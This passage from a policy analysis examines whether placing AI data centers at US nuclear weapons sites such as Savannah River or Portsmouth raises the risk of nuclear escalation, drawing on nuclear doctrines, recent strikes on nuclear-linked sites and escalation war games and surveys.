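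The United States might put bombers on alert and send more missile submarines to sea. It would certainly hunt for the submarine that had fired. Russia could not tell whether the Americans were looking for that submarine or for the ones that carry its long-range nuclear missiles, a problem Posen identified in the 1980s. Russia would then have a real reason to fear for its nuclear forces. The risk of nuclear war comes from the American response, and the loss of the plant matters only because it may make that response harsher.

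Most of the scenario would be the same if the data center were in Saline Township, Michigan, rather than at a weapons site. Washington would still not know what kind of warheads were coming, and the US Navy would still hunt the submarine. At a weapons site, the target would also be uncertain, so Washington might think Russia had attacked the arsenal's supply of tritium. At Portsmouth, anyone who knew that the diffusion plant had closed would find it hard to believe that Russia was attacking the arsenal. But the officer reading out the target in the last few minutes might know only that it was a uranium enrichment site.

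A long-range ballistic missile, which officials would presume to be nuclear, would cause more alarm. But a single missile heading for South Carolina would not threaten the American silos, which are on and around the northern Great Plains, so the president could wait for it to land without losing them.

### What the nuclear powers say they would do

A rival planning an attack on the computers would want to know whether it could lead to a nuclear response. According to Generous and colleagues, nobody knows which attacks on AI infrastructure states would tolerate. They recommend that countries agree on rules for such attacks. Until they do, a rival can only consult each country's *declaratory policy*, its public statements about when it might use nuclear weapons.

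| Policy | Would it cover a conventional attack on a weapons laboratory or plant? | On a data center beside one? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Possibly; the wording is open-ended | Possibly, as civilian infrastructure, if the effects were severe enough |
| United States, 2022 | Only if the attack counted as "strategic-level" | Unlikely, under the same test |
| Russia, November 2024 | Yes for some kinds of weapon; otherwise only in extreme cases | Yes for the same kinds of weapon |
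| China, since 1964 | No | No |

American policy matters most here because the sites are American. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, from the first Trump administration, said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or attack-warning systems.

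Laboratories and warhead plants are not on that list, but they could count as infrastructure, and the review's list was explicitly not exhaustive. A data center is more obviously infrastructure, but wrecking one would hardly be an extreme circumstance unless much of the country depended on it. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton calls the threat of a nuclear response to attacks on command systems disproportionate and warns that adversaries may dismiss it as bluster. A nuclear threat to protect a factory or a data center would be even less credible.

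The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the list. It kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" and said nuclear weapons were needed to deter nuclear attacks and a "narrow range" of other strategic-level attacks with very serious consequences, which it didn't specify. Destroying Savannah River's tritium plant might qualify in a long war, since the whole arsenal depends on it, but destroying the data center alone probably would not.

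It is unclear how much of the 2022 wording the second Trump administration accepts. In its January 2026 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon promises to modernize the nuclear arsenal but gives no new list of attacks that could bring a nuclear response. American governments leave such questions open on purpose, so that an enemy can't work out how much it can safely attack. But a rival could then easily convince itself that the computers were safe to attack.

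Russia's nuclear doctrine would matter if the United States retaliated in kind, for example by bombing computers at Sarov, the closed city where Russia designs warheads. The version President Putin approved in November 2024 lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on important state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. That condition would cover a command post but not a laboratory or a warhead plant, because Russia could still fire its missiles without either.

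Two of the other conditions depend on the type of weapon, whatever its target. Russia might use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory, or that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border. A conventional ballistic missile aimed at a data center in Sarov would meet the first condition, as would one aimed anywhere else in Russia, but sabotage by a small team would meet neither.

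The remaining conditions are the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies, and a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. Losing one laboratory would fall far short of such a threat. The doctrine also lists dangers that Russia wants its nuclear weapons to deter, including the destruction of environmentally hazardous sites. A plutonium plant would qualify, but the list doesn't specify when Russia would use the weapons.

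China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to any conventional attack, whether on a warhead plant, a data center or even China's missiles. According to Acton and colleagues, almost all Chinese analysts trust it, while foreign officials and experts are more doubtful, particularly about how China would respond to an attack on its nuclear forces.

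If China kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, any missile it fired at Savannah River before the United States had used nuclear weapons would be conventional. An American officer with ten minutes to assess the missile would have to decide whether to trust that promise.

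## What happened when nuclear-armed states' nuclear sites came under conventional attack?

Since 2024, non-nuclear missiles and drones have hit or landed near several sites tied to nuclear weapons. None of these attacks led to nuclear use. The two that most resemble a strike on Savannah River happened in early 2026, and in both the nuclear work at risk was production. Iran fired missiles at towns near Israel's nuclear research center, and Ukraine hit a factory that makes Russian nuclear missiles.

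### Iran's missiles on Dimona and Arad

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Outside experts have little doubt that it has them and that their plutonium came from a reactor at the Negev Nuclear Research Center in the southern desert.

On March 21, 2026, three weeks into Iran's war with the United States and Israel, an air strike hit Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Hours later, Iranian missiles got past Israel's air defenses and landed in Dimona and Arad, the largest towns near Israel's nuclear research center. They injured about 180 people, 116 in Arad and 64 in Dimona, according to *Trump threatens to 'obliterate' Iran's power plants* (2026), an NPR report published by WYSU. The blast in Arad damaged at least ten apartment buildings.

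The center is 13 kilometers from Dimona, according to The Nation Thailand's *Iran fires missiles at city near Israeli nuclear facility* (2026). *Israel says 'war is not close to ending'* (Magdy, Lidman and Lawless, 2026) instead gives distances of about 20 kilometers from Dimona and 35 from Arad. All of these distances are far beyond the blast of a conventional warhead. L'Orient Today (2026) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had no indication of damage to the center and no reports of abnormal radiation.

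It isn't clear that Iran was trying to hit the center. Iranian media described it as the target, but News On AIR's *Missiles Fired Toward Dimona & Negev Nuclear Research Centre* (2026) cites Iranian-linked outlets that mentioned only its "vicinity". Misses of 13 and 35 kilometers would be very large for modern ballistic missiles. Iran may well have aimed at the towns to show that it could reach the reactor. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, drew attention to that reach, writing that Israel's failure to intercept missiles over "the heavily protected Dimona area" marked a new phase of the war.

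Iran's Tasnim news agency said the missiles were retaliation for the strike on Natanz. Israel had already denied carrying out that strike, and the Pentagon declined to comment, although NPR's report attributes the strike to Israel. Iran retaliated within hours, without any public agreement about who had attacked. A government whose nuclear site has just been attacked may retaliate before investigators establish who was responsible.

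Israel's known response was conventional. Its military kept bombing Iran overnight, as it had for weeks. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu described "a very difficult evening", and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, called for "maximum military restraint" near nuclear facilities. Within days another Iranian missile landed in Dimona, this time injuring nobody, according to New Kerala's *Iranian Missile Strikes Near Israel's Secret Nuclear Site in Dimona* (2026).

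Israel's case fits the argument that losing a weapons factory doesn't pressure a state to act quickly. Even a direct hit on the reactor would have left intact Israel's existing weapons and the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry them. But the incoming missiles didn't hit the reactor, so Israel never had to decide how to respond to losing it.

### Ukraine's strike on the Votkinsk missile plant

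On the night of February 20, 2026, Ukraine hit the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant with its domestically built Flamingo cruise missiles. The plant is about 1,400 kilometers from Ukraine, Oelofse (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *Ukraine strikes missile plant deep inside Russia*.

The Votkinsk factory makes missiles for both conventional and nuclear war. Its Iskanders are short-range ballistic missiles that Russia regularly fires at Ukraine with conventional warheads. The factory also makes the Yars, a land-based long-range missile, and the Bulava, which Russia's newest missile submarines carry, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine hit Russian factory behind Yars and Bulava nuclear missiles* (2026). Votkinsk is therefore central to Russia's nuclear forces, but it handles no nuclear material because Russia makes the warheads elsewhere.

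Ukraine's General Staff says the strike destroyed workshop No. 22, according to hromadske's *Ukraine's General Staff verifies Flamingo hit on Russia's Votkinsk plant workshop* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Long-Range Ukrainian Strike Hits ICBM Plant 800 Miles Inside Russia* (2026) reports that independent analysts who studied images of the damage first placed it at workshop No. 19, used for stamping and plating metal, and estimated the hole in the roof at 30 by 24 meters. A direct hit on the plant is well established, but the exact building is less certain, and nobody outside Russia knows how much missile production was lost.

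Russian officials said little. The regional governor, Alexander Brechalov, announced that Ukrainian drones had attacked "one of the facilities" in the region and caused damage and casualties, but he didn't name the plant, according to Kyiv Post's *Iskander Missile Plant Hit in Strike Deep Inside Russia’s Udmurtia*. RBC-Ukraine's *Flamingo strike on Iskander missile plant* (2026) reports that the authorities first counted one person injured and later 11. No nuclear response followed. A government puts itself under less pressure to retaliate when it describes a strike on its missile factory as damage to an unnamed facility.

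### Russian radars and bombers

Two earlier Ukrainian attacks came closer to what entanglement theorists worry about, because they hit parts of Russia's nuclear forces and warning system directly.

In May 2024 drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. A few days later Ukraine sent a drone at another radar near Orsk, well over a thousand kilometers from the front, but there was no clear sign of serious damage. The radars are designed to detect incoming ballistic missiles, but a Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia was also using them to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. US officials disputed that the sites were helping Russia's war effort and told Kyiv they were concerned that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former head of the country's space agency, accused Washington of being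 behind the Armavir strike.

This was close to Acton's case of misinterpreted warning, but Russia did not respond as though a nuclear attack was coming. That may be because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to fire once the radar was disabled, and because the two radars face mostly south, while missiles from American silos would come over the Arctic.

The second attack, on June 1, 2025, was much bigger. Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones from trucks it had smuggled into Russia and flew them at several long-range bomber bases. Ukraine said it had damaged or destroyed over 40 bombers, about a third of the fleet. Moscow admitted that several were hit, and video on social media showed only a couple of bombers hit, according to *Ukraine’s drone attack on Russian warplanes was a serious blow*, a news report republished by MCAC, a Maryland state security center. US officials later estimated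 that roughly 20 were hit and half of those were destroyed.

These bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional ones at Ukrainian cities. There is no sign that the drones hit any nuclear warheads, which Russia normally stores separately. President Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond. On June 6, Russia fired more than 400 drones and dozens of missiles at Ukraine, which its Defense Ministry called a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

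Ukraine continued its attacks that same night, targeting fuel supplies for the Engels bomber base and, it said, the Dyagilevo air base (The Moscow Times, *Ukraine targets Russian airbases, defense plant in overnight drone strikes*, 2025). It had already hit Engels in March (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Residents evacuated after Ukrainian drone strike causes major fire*, 2025). Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter Ukraine from attacking Russian bomber bases.

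### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the only one of these cases in which both sides had nuclear weapons. It began when India fired missiles into Pakistan, in response to a massacre of tourists in Indian-held Kashmir. Early on May 10, India struck several Pakistani air bases. Satellite images later showed damage at two that matter here:

- Nur Khan, in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.
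- Mushaf, near Sargodha, which is a few miles from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan once tested weapon designs without a nuclear explosion and may keep weapons.

Those strikes are established. Social media posts also claimed that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak, but this has not been established. The Indian government denied the claim, according to South Asian Voices, a website of the Stimson Center in Washington. The IAEA said it knew of no radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan.

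Pakistan retaliated with conventional attacks on Indian bases. Reports that morning said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defense minister denied that a meeting was scheduled. The reports may have been a nuclear signal, a mistake, or both. A ceasefire began the same day.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan had a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah is a politician, not an officer, and had a motive to make India look reckless. But an American officer watching a missile approach Savannah River would face the same problem he described, though with more time. Pakistan evidently didn't launch any nuclear weapons before the missile landed, which is what Acton expects of a state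 whose forces can survive a small attack.

India and Pakistan also have a safeguard that the United States lacks with Russia and China. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they have exchanged lists of these sites for more than three decades, even when relations were bad. The agreement doesn't protect an air base next to a nuclear headquarters.

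### A blast at Russia's main warhead laboratory

No attack on any of Russia's warhead laboratories or plants has been confirmed. But on the evening of December 3, 2026, an explosion killed five people at the nuclear center in Sarov, where Russia designs warheads. Ukrainian drones were flying over the same region that night.

The Sarov nuclear center first reported an incident with "serious consequences" during scheduled work but gave no cause, according to Meduza's *Nuclear center in Sarov, in Russia’s Nizhny Novgorod region, reports an incident* (2026). The governor said more than 80 drones had attacked the region. Ukraine's military said it had hit a munitions factory in Dzerzhinsk, about 150 kilometers north of Sarov, and didn't mention the center, according to ABC News' *Blast inside Russia’s main nuclear research center kills 5, officials say* (2026).

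*Не співпадає по часу* (Бурдейна, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, reports that some Russian pro-war bloggers connected the two events and began to discuss a nuclear response, citing Russia's nuclear doctrine. No official had reported an attack. One of them, Alexander Kots, pointed out that the times didn't match, since the air-raid alert came at around 11 p.m. and local channels had written nothing about air defenses firing. He added that if the events were connected after all, Russia had grounds for a nuclear strike on Ukraine and on any Western nuclear power that had helped it.

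The center soon said that a gunpowder charge had exploded in a workshop that makes conventional munitions, according to the Associated Press's *Blast at Russia’s main nuclear arms research center kills 5* (2026). The Insider's *Russia tells IAEA that incident which killed five at nuclear center* (2026) reports that Russia told the IAEA the event was "entirely unrelated to any external influence". Both accounts come from Russian authorities, who might prefer not to admit an attack, but no public information contradicts them.

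For several hours, people with large audiences knew of an explosion at a warhead laboratory and an air raid in the same region but had no explanation, and some of them thought of nuclear weapons. Russian officials had people at the site who could tell them the explosion was an accident, but after a real attack those people could not have told them what the enemy had meant to hit.

Ukraine could probably attack this part of the Russian complex if it wanted to. In August 2025 its drones hit a plant making cruise missile parts in Arzamas, roughly 70 kilometers from Sarov, according to the Kyiv Independent's *1 killed, 2 injured as drones strike aerospace plant*. (The two cities are easily confused because Sarov's Soviet code name was Arzamas-16.) In April 2026 Ukrainian drones reached the Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk regions for the first time, according to The Moscow Times' *Sverdlovsk, Chelyabinsk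 Regions Report First Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). Those regions contain Russia's second warhead laboratory, at Snezhinsk, and the Mayak plant, which makes tritium. There are no reports of an attack on either site.

Drones have hit Russian nuclear power stations. In August 2025, damage to a transformer halved the output of one reactor at Kursk, according to S&P Global (2025). In October, a drone exploded against a cooling tower at Novovoronezh, according to the plant's operator (Meduza, *Russia says Ukraine attempted drone attack on nuclear plant’s cooling tower*, 2025). Such strikes raise fears of a radiation leak but give a government little reason to fear for its arsenal.

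### Why the attackers chose these targets

| Attack | What it hit | Link to nuclear weapons | What the two sides said | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian radars, May 2024 | Radar at Armavir; a drone also flew at one near Orsk | Direct: the radars warn of nuclear attack | Ukraine: Russia used them to track Ukrainian weapons. Russian senator: the US was behind it | No known nuclear response |
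| Pakistani air bases, May 2025 | Nur Khan, Mushaf and others | Close to a nuclear headquarters and a possible weapons store | India: it did not hit the Kirana Hills. Pakistan: it had seconds to judge one missile | Conventional strikes on Indian bases; disputed reports of a nuclear command meeting |
| Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | Long-range bombers | Direct: the aircraft can carry nuclear missiles | Ukraine: over 40 aircraft hit. Russia: several | Large missile and drone attack on Ukraine |
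| Votkinsk, February 2026 | At least one missile workshop | Direct: the plant makes nuclear-capable missiles, though not warheads | Ukraine: it destroyed a workshop. Russian governor: drones hit an unnamed facility | No known nuclear response |
| Dimona and Arad, March 2026 | Homes in two towns | 13 to 20 km and about 35 km from the research center | Iran: retaliation for Natanz. Israel: it had not attacked Natanz | Continued conventional bombing of Iran |

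Ukraine had a conventional military reason to hit each of its three nuclear-related targets. The Votkinsk plant makes the Iskander missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine. The bombers were launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine believed the radars were tracking its drones. The labs at Sarov and Snezhinsk design nuclear warheads, which Russia isn't using in this war, and Ukraine seems not to have attacked either site.

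This pattern is evidence against the idea that a nuclear setting would protect a data center. Attackers struck sites with a nuclear role when those sites also mattered to the current war. Savannah River today is more like Snezhinsk, but it would become more like Votkinsk if US forces came to rely on AI running there. However, Ukraine was fighting for survival and had few ways to hurt Russia at long range, while China or Russia would have a much wider choice of American targets and more to lose.

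The five cases also show that a government can absorb a conventional strike on its nuclear forces or factories without using nuclear weapons, as Russia did repeatedly. Ukraine has also sent large numbers of drones into Russia many times since November 2024. Russia's doctrine treats this as a possible ground for nuclear use, but in practice Russia has been far more cautious than a literal reading of the doctrine suggests.

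### How little five cases can prove

Five attacks without a nuclear response can't show that the risk is low. If each attack independently had a 45 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, all five would still pass without it about one time in twenty (0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the five cases therefore rule out only a risk above 45 percent per attack. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent would take about 300 such attacks. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was near 45 percent, but that view rests mostly on arguments about how leaders behave, not on the number of attacks.

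Ukraine and Iran chose their targets and presumably avoided whatever they thought most likely to bring a nuclear reply, so the attacks that took place were probably safer than the average attack on such sites would be.

More importantly, most of these attacks could not have been mistaken for a nuclear attack or the prelude to one, which is the mistake that matters at Savannah River. Neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so Russian and Israeli leaders did not have to wonder whether incoming missiles carried nuclear warheads or whether a nuclear attack would follow. American leaders would have to wonder about both if Russia or China fired at South Carolina. Only the Indian missiles posed that problem, and the crisis ended within hours of the strike on Nur Khan.

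None of the five attacks was on the United States, either. By February 2026 Russia had been at war for four years, and drones over its factories were routine. A missile strike on South Carolina or Ohio would be the first foreign military attack on the US mainland since the Second World War, and the public would overwhelmingly demand retaliation. None of the five attacks involved a data center, and no state has yet had to work out whether an attacker was targeting a data center or the weapons site next to it. Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf do show that a state will attack them in wartime.

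However, South Asian Voices argues that repeated strikes on nuclear facilities are gradually lowering the barrier to the next one. A planner who has watched Ukraine hit bombers, radars and a missile factory without a nuclear response might conclude that such targets are fairly safe to attack. If so, the number of attacks could grow, and the total risk with it, even if the risk of each attack stayed the same.

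### Could an attack on Dimona lead to nuclear use?

Louis René Beres, a political scientist who led a panel on nuclear strategy for Israel's prime minister Ariel Sharon, thinks an enemy attack on the Dimona reactor "could prompt Israeli escalation to nuclear conflict". He wrote this in *After the Iran War* (2026), published a month after the missiles landed. He believes it could happen even if the attacker had no nuclear weapons and the damage caused no major release of radiation.

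Beres doesn't explain how damage to a reactor could lead to an order to use nuclear weapons. He says more generally that Israel might answer a massive conventional attack with nuclear weapons if its leaders thought the enemy was holding nuclear or other unconventional weapons in reserve, or if they believed nothing else could save the country from annihilation. He rules out a nuclear reply only if the attack was conventional, similar to earlier ones, and aimed purely at military targets.

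The March attack didn't clearly meet that last condition, since the missiles wrecked apartment buildings, and Israel still responded conventionally. That is some evidence that Israeli leaders are more restrained than his account allows for. It doesn't refute him, because he was writing about an attack on the reactor itself and claimed only what such an attack "could prompt", which a single conventional response can't disprove.

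Only one of his two circumstances applies to the American sites. Destroying one plant or data center would not threaten the United States with annihilation, but any attack by Russia or China would come from an enemy with nuclear weapons in reserve, which was never true of Iran.

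## What do war games and surveys show about escalation?

The recent attacks on nuclear sites differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much any single feature mattered. Researchers try to isolate the effect of one feature by inventing a crisis and changing one detail at a time. In a war game, small teams spend a few hours playing a country's leaders. In a survey experiment, hundreds of people each read one of several versions of a short scenario and answer questions about it, and the researchers compare the answers across versions.

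No published war game or survey appears to have tested an attack on a data center at a weapons site. The closest studies cover parts of the problem, such as hacking into a nuclear command system or a cyberattack that does as much damage as an air strike.

### A way into the enemy's nuclear command

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and Harvard. About 70 percent of the players were American, more than half were senior professionals, and 16 percent had nuclear expertise.

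Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The game randomly varied whether teams had a way to hack the neighbor's nuclear command and control that would probably stop it from launching, and whether they learned that the neighbor could do the same to them. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent of teams did, and all of them had the hacking tool.

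| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbor, not vulnerable itself | 41% | 21% |
| Could hack the neighbor, also vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 29 teams, so the gap between 28 and 41 percent is about four teams and could easily be chance. The pattern in nuclear use is less likely to be chance. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, all of them with the tool, and the odds of that happening by luck are below 1 in 500.

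In the first scenario, 60 percent of the players on vulnerable-only teams said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, as did 48 percent in the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to be the dangerous ones, because they might fire their weapons before losing control of them. Some vulnerable teams did, however, hand launch authority to lower commanders or to automated systems, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

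Teams with the hacking tool were very confident in it, although their instructions did not guarantee how long it would work. In the second scenario, the tool was used by 82 percent of the teams that had it and were not vulnerable to hacking themselves, and by 92 percent of those that had it and were vulnerable. A little over 30 percent of the teams without the tool included one in their plans anyway. Players often called hacking less escalatory because it was harder to see, but many combined it with air strikes or commando raids on the neighbor's nuclear forces.

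The nuclear-use figures don't apply to a data center beside a weapons plant. The tool in the game was supposed to disable an entire arsenal, and nothing at Savannah River or Portsmouth would give an attacker that ability. A follow-up paper, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that highly centralized command or information-processing nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A big AI campus would be such a node only if US nuclear forces came to depend on it.

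The players' overconfidence is more relevant, because a Chinese or Russian planner considering sabotaging an American training run could also overestimate the chances of succeeding and of staying hidden.

The game can't show how a crisis escalates, because each team wrote a plan for each scenario with no live opponent to respond. In the hypothetical missile strike on Savannah River, most of the danger came from Russia's reaction to the American response.

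### The same damage, by hacking or by missile

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people judge an attack by the damage or by the weapon. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read about a cyber, air or nuclear attack on critical US infrastructure that had either severe or milder consequences.

When a hypothetical attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of survey respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear, two researchers wrote for the politics website Good Authority. Their 2019 journal article, *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, uses "firebreak" to mean a line that fighting tends not to cross, such as the one between hacking and bombing.

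A missile strike on a given site would probably create more public pressure for military retaliation than a cyberattack that did the same damage. The gap was 13 points, but 42 percent is still a large share. The story also involved thousands of deaths, while an attack on a data center might kill nobody. The respondents were members of the public, who had no intelligence reports and no responsibility for the result.

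Researchers disagree about the reason for the gap. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may struggle to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, and that it is harder to know who is behind one. Hedgecock and Sukin argue in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) that how covert an attack is matters more than the weapon used. If they are right, sabotage by unidentified agents at Savannah River might bring a milder response than an openly declared cyberattack.

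For *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), the same two researchers, Sukin and Hedgecock, later surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The survey described an attack in Somalia that left four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians dead or wounded. The researchers varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether it came from Iran's army, insurgents backed by Iran, or insurgents with no known backer. Each cadet then chose one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to attacking a state.

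Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it went from hacking to physical force, or from a proxy group to the state behind it. By this count, 40.7 percent of the cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0 percent after an armed one. The scoring explains some of this difference, because cadets who read about an armed attack had fewer ways to escalate, but it doesn't explain all of it. After an armed attack by Iranian-backed insurgents, the cadets escalated 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent if they had chosen from the list at random. After a cyberattack by the same group, they escalated 54 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for random choices.

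The plain choices are easier to interpret:

- About a third of the cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force, so the firebreak leaks.
- Only 12 percent answered an armed attack with a cyberattack. This counts against the idea, which the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) discusses, that hacking gives leaders a gentler way out of a crisis.
- When Iran's army carried out the attack, 27 percent wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran, 7 percent did.

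The last result suggests that a rival who attacked the data centers through criminals or hired saboteurs would face less severe retaliation than one who fired on them from a submarine, even if Washington was fairly sure who had sent the saboteurs. This is tentative, because American leaders might be more cautious with Russia than the cadets were with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, or much angrier about an attack in South Carolina than about one in Somalia.

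### Does it matter what the attackers hit?

None of these experiments changed only the site. Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave came closer in a survey about cyberattacks, which Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* summarizes. Americans' support for retaliation depended heavily on how much harm an attack did and who launched it, and less on whether it hit a business, a hospital or the military. If the same holds for weapons sites, the public might care more about the number of dead at Savannah River than about the tritium plant nearby. But the finding may not carry over, because hospitals and businesses are ordinary places that don't make people think of nuclear war.

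A 2017 war game at the Naval War College included nuclear targets. About 125 people, many of them from companies that run critical infrastructure, responded to 33 cyberattacks across 14 industries. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* reports that every player treated any loss of life as a national security incident, but that they found no level of economic damage that counted as one. By that standard, a cyberattack that wrecked billions of dollars' worth of chips at Portsmouth without killing anyone might not count as a national security incident.

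The players asked for government help almost 50 times over two days. Only three of those requests were for military retaliation, and all three followed major attacks on the electricity and nuclear industries. Three requests are too few to show whether nuclear targets provoke people more or whether the players were reacting to the harm, since some of the attacks in the game caused nuclear fallout.

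A better test is under way in a survey of American adults designed by Sukin and Seitz, political scientists at Oxford. Respondents consider attacks on the United States that vary by target (a conventional military base, a nuclear facility or a civilian facility) and by weapon (conventional or nuclear). They say whether they would retaliate or make concessions, how hard they would hit back, and why. The results could show whether a conventional attack on a nuclear facility makes Americans more willing to use nuclear weapons, but not how they react when the target is a civilian building on nuclear land.

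### Retaliation people can see

Leaders under pressure to respond might be able to satisfy the public without using much force. In *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (2025), Shandler reports a survey experiment in which people judged a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. He concludes that even minor cyberattacks with little practical effect can placate voters who expect strong military action.

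Participants in exercises about an attack on the US homeland were less sure. One argued that retaliation had to be visible because nobody would know about a covert cyber operation, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), a website that republishes policy research. Another wanted a proportional response that "causes real pain to the Kremlin" but also eases tensions, and struggled to say what it would be. All the groups wanted to retaliate without making the crisis worse, but Russian leaders could still see the response they chose as escalation.

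Restraint in war games may also overstate how reluctant Americans are to use nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that a substantial percentage of survey respondents supported using them against Iranian civilians to shorten a costly ground war that the United States would win anyway. Iran couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas the neighbor in Schneider's game could. The respondents also answered alone, while one player in the war game complained of being "overruled and impeached" by teammates for wanting to use the arsenal.

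### Exercises about the AI race

The exercise closest to the motive behind MAIM comes from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a discussion in which participants advised the American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Later they heard that an American company claimed to have built AGI already.

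Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a big advantage recommended more aggressive action and took more seriously options that could destabilize relations with China. Those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity leaned towards an understanding with Beijing. These results support the critics' point that MAIM depends on what governments believe about AI, but they don't show how Chinese officials would think. The crisis was also about China's program and a company's claim, and didn't include an attack on a data center.

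Other recent exercises deal with different dangers. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one on AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks, in which members of two House committees took part on July 21, 2026. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* mentions another, on building AI into nuclear command systems, and calls for more games with a proper experimental design.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would present every participant with the same attack on a data center and vary only the location, for which four descriptions would be enough. The building, its owner, the damage, the number of dead and the military's use of the computers would stay the same, and the attack would not damage any weapons plant.

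| Site | What participants learn about it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rural land with no nuclear history |
| Closed plant | It once enriched uranium for weapons and no longer does |
| Working plant, label only | It is "a nuclear weapons site" |
| Working plant, explained | It handles tritium for warheads, and losing it would not stop any missile from launching |

Half the participants would read about a cyberattack and half about a cruise missile, for eight versions in all. They would answer twice, first knowing only where the intrusion or missile was, and again after learning what it had damaged. Each time, they would estimate the chance that the attacker was targeting the arsenal and choose a response. The options would include putting nuclear forces on alert and attacking the rival's own weapons plants.

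If respondents gave the same answers for all four sites, the location would probably matter little to how Americans respond. If they were more alarmed about the working plant when given only a label, but not when given an explanation, that would suggest the problem is ignorance, and briefing officials in advance could help. If they were just as alarmed with the explanation, the danger would be harder to remove.

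A second group of teams should play the attacker, since a data center's location at a weapons site might also deter a rival from attacking. Each team would choose among several similar data centers, one of them at a weapons site. It could take any step on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, from spying to missile strikes, or do nothing. A live opposing team would then respond, which Schneider's game didn't allow.

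The survey is affordable. Researchers would need about 390 people per version, or roughly 3,100 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support for retaliation from 42 to 52 percent. Nuclear use in a war game is much harder to study because it is rare. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent of teams would take about 2,300 teams per version, or more than 10,000 players. A war game of realistic size would therefore have to measure alerts, choices of target and beliefs about the attacker's intent instead.

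## How much risk is added, at which site and compared with what?

No experiment has measured the added risk, so any figure for it is a guess. Better data would not settle the whole argument, because the two sides often compare different things.

People who worry about the data centers tend to compare a weapons site that has one with the same site without one. On that comparison, the computers at Savannah River would give a rival a new reason to attack. People who worry less tend to assume that somebody will build the data center anyway, so they compare building it at Savannah River with building it at a non-nuclear site two counties away. The location then matters only if the nuclear surroundings make an attack more or less likely, or more dangerous.

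The right comparison depends on the question. A resident of Aiken, a city near Savannah River, may want to know whether the project makes the area more dangerous, which requires comparing the risk at the site with and without the project. An official who has already decided to build a gigawatt of computing and is choosing where needs to compare the risk at the possible sites.

### A worked example with invented numbers

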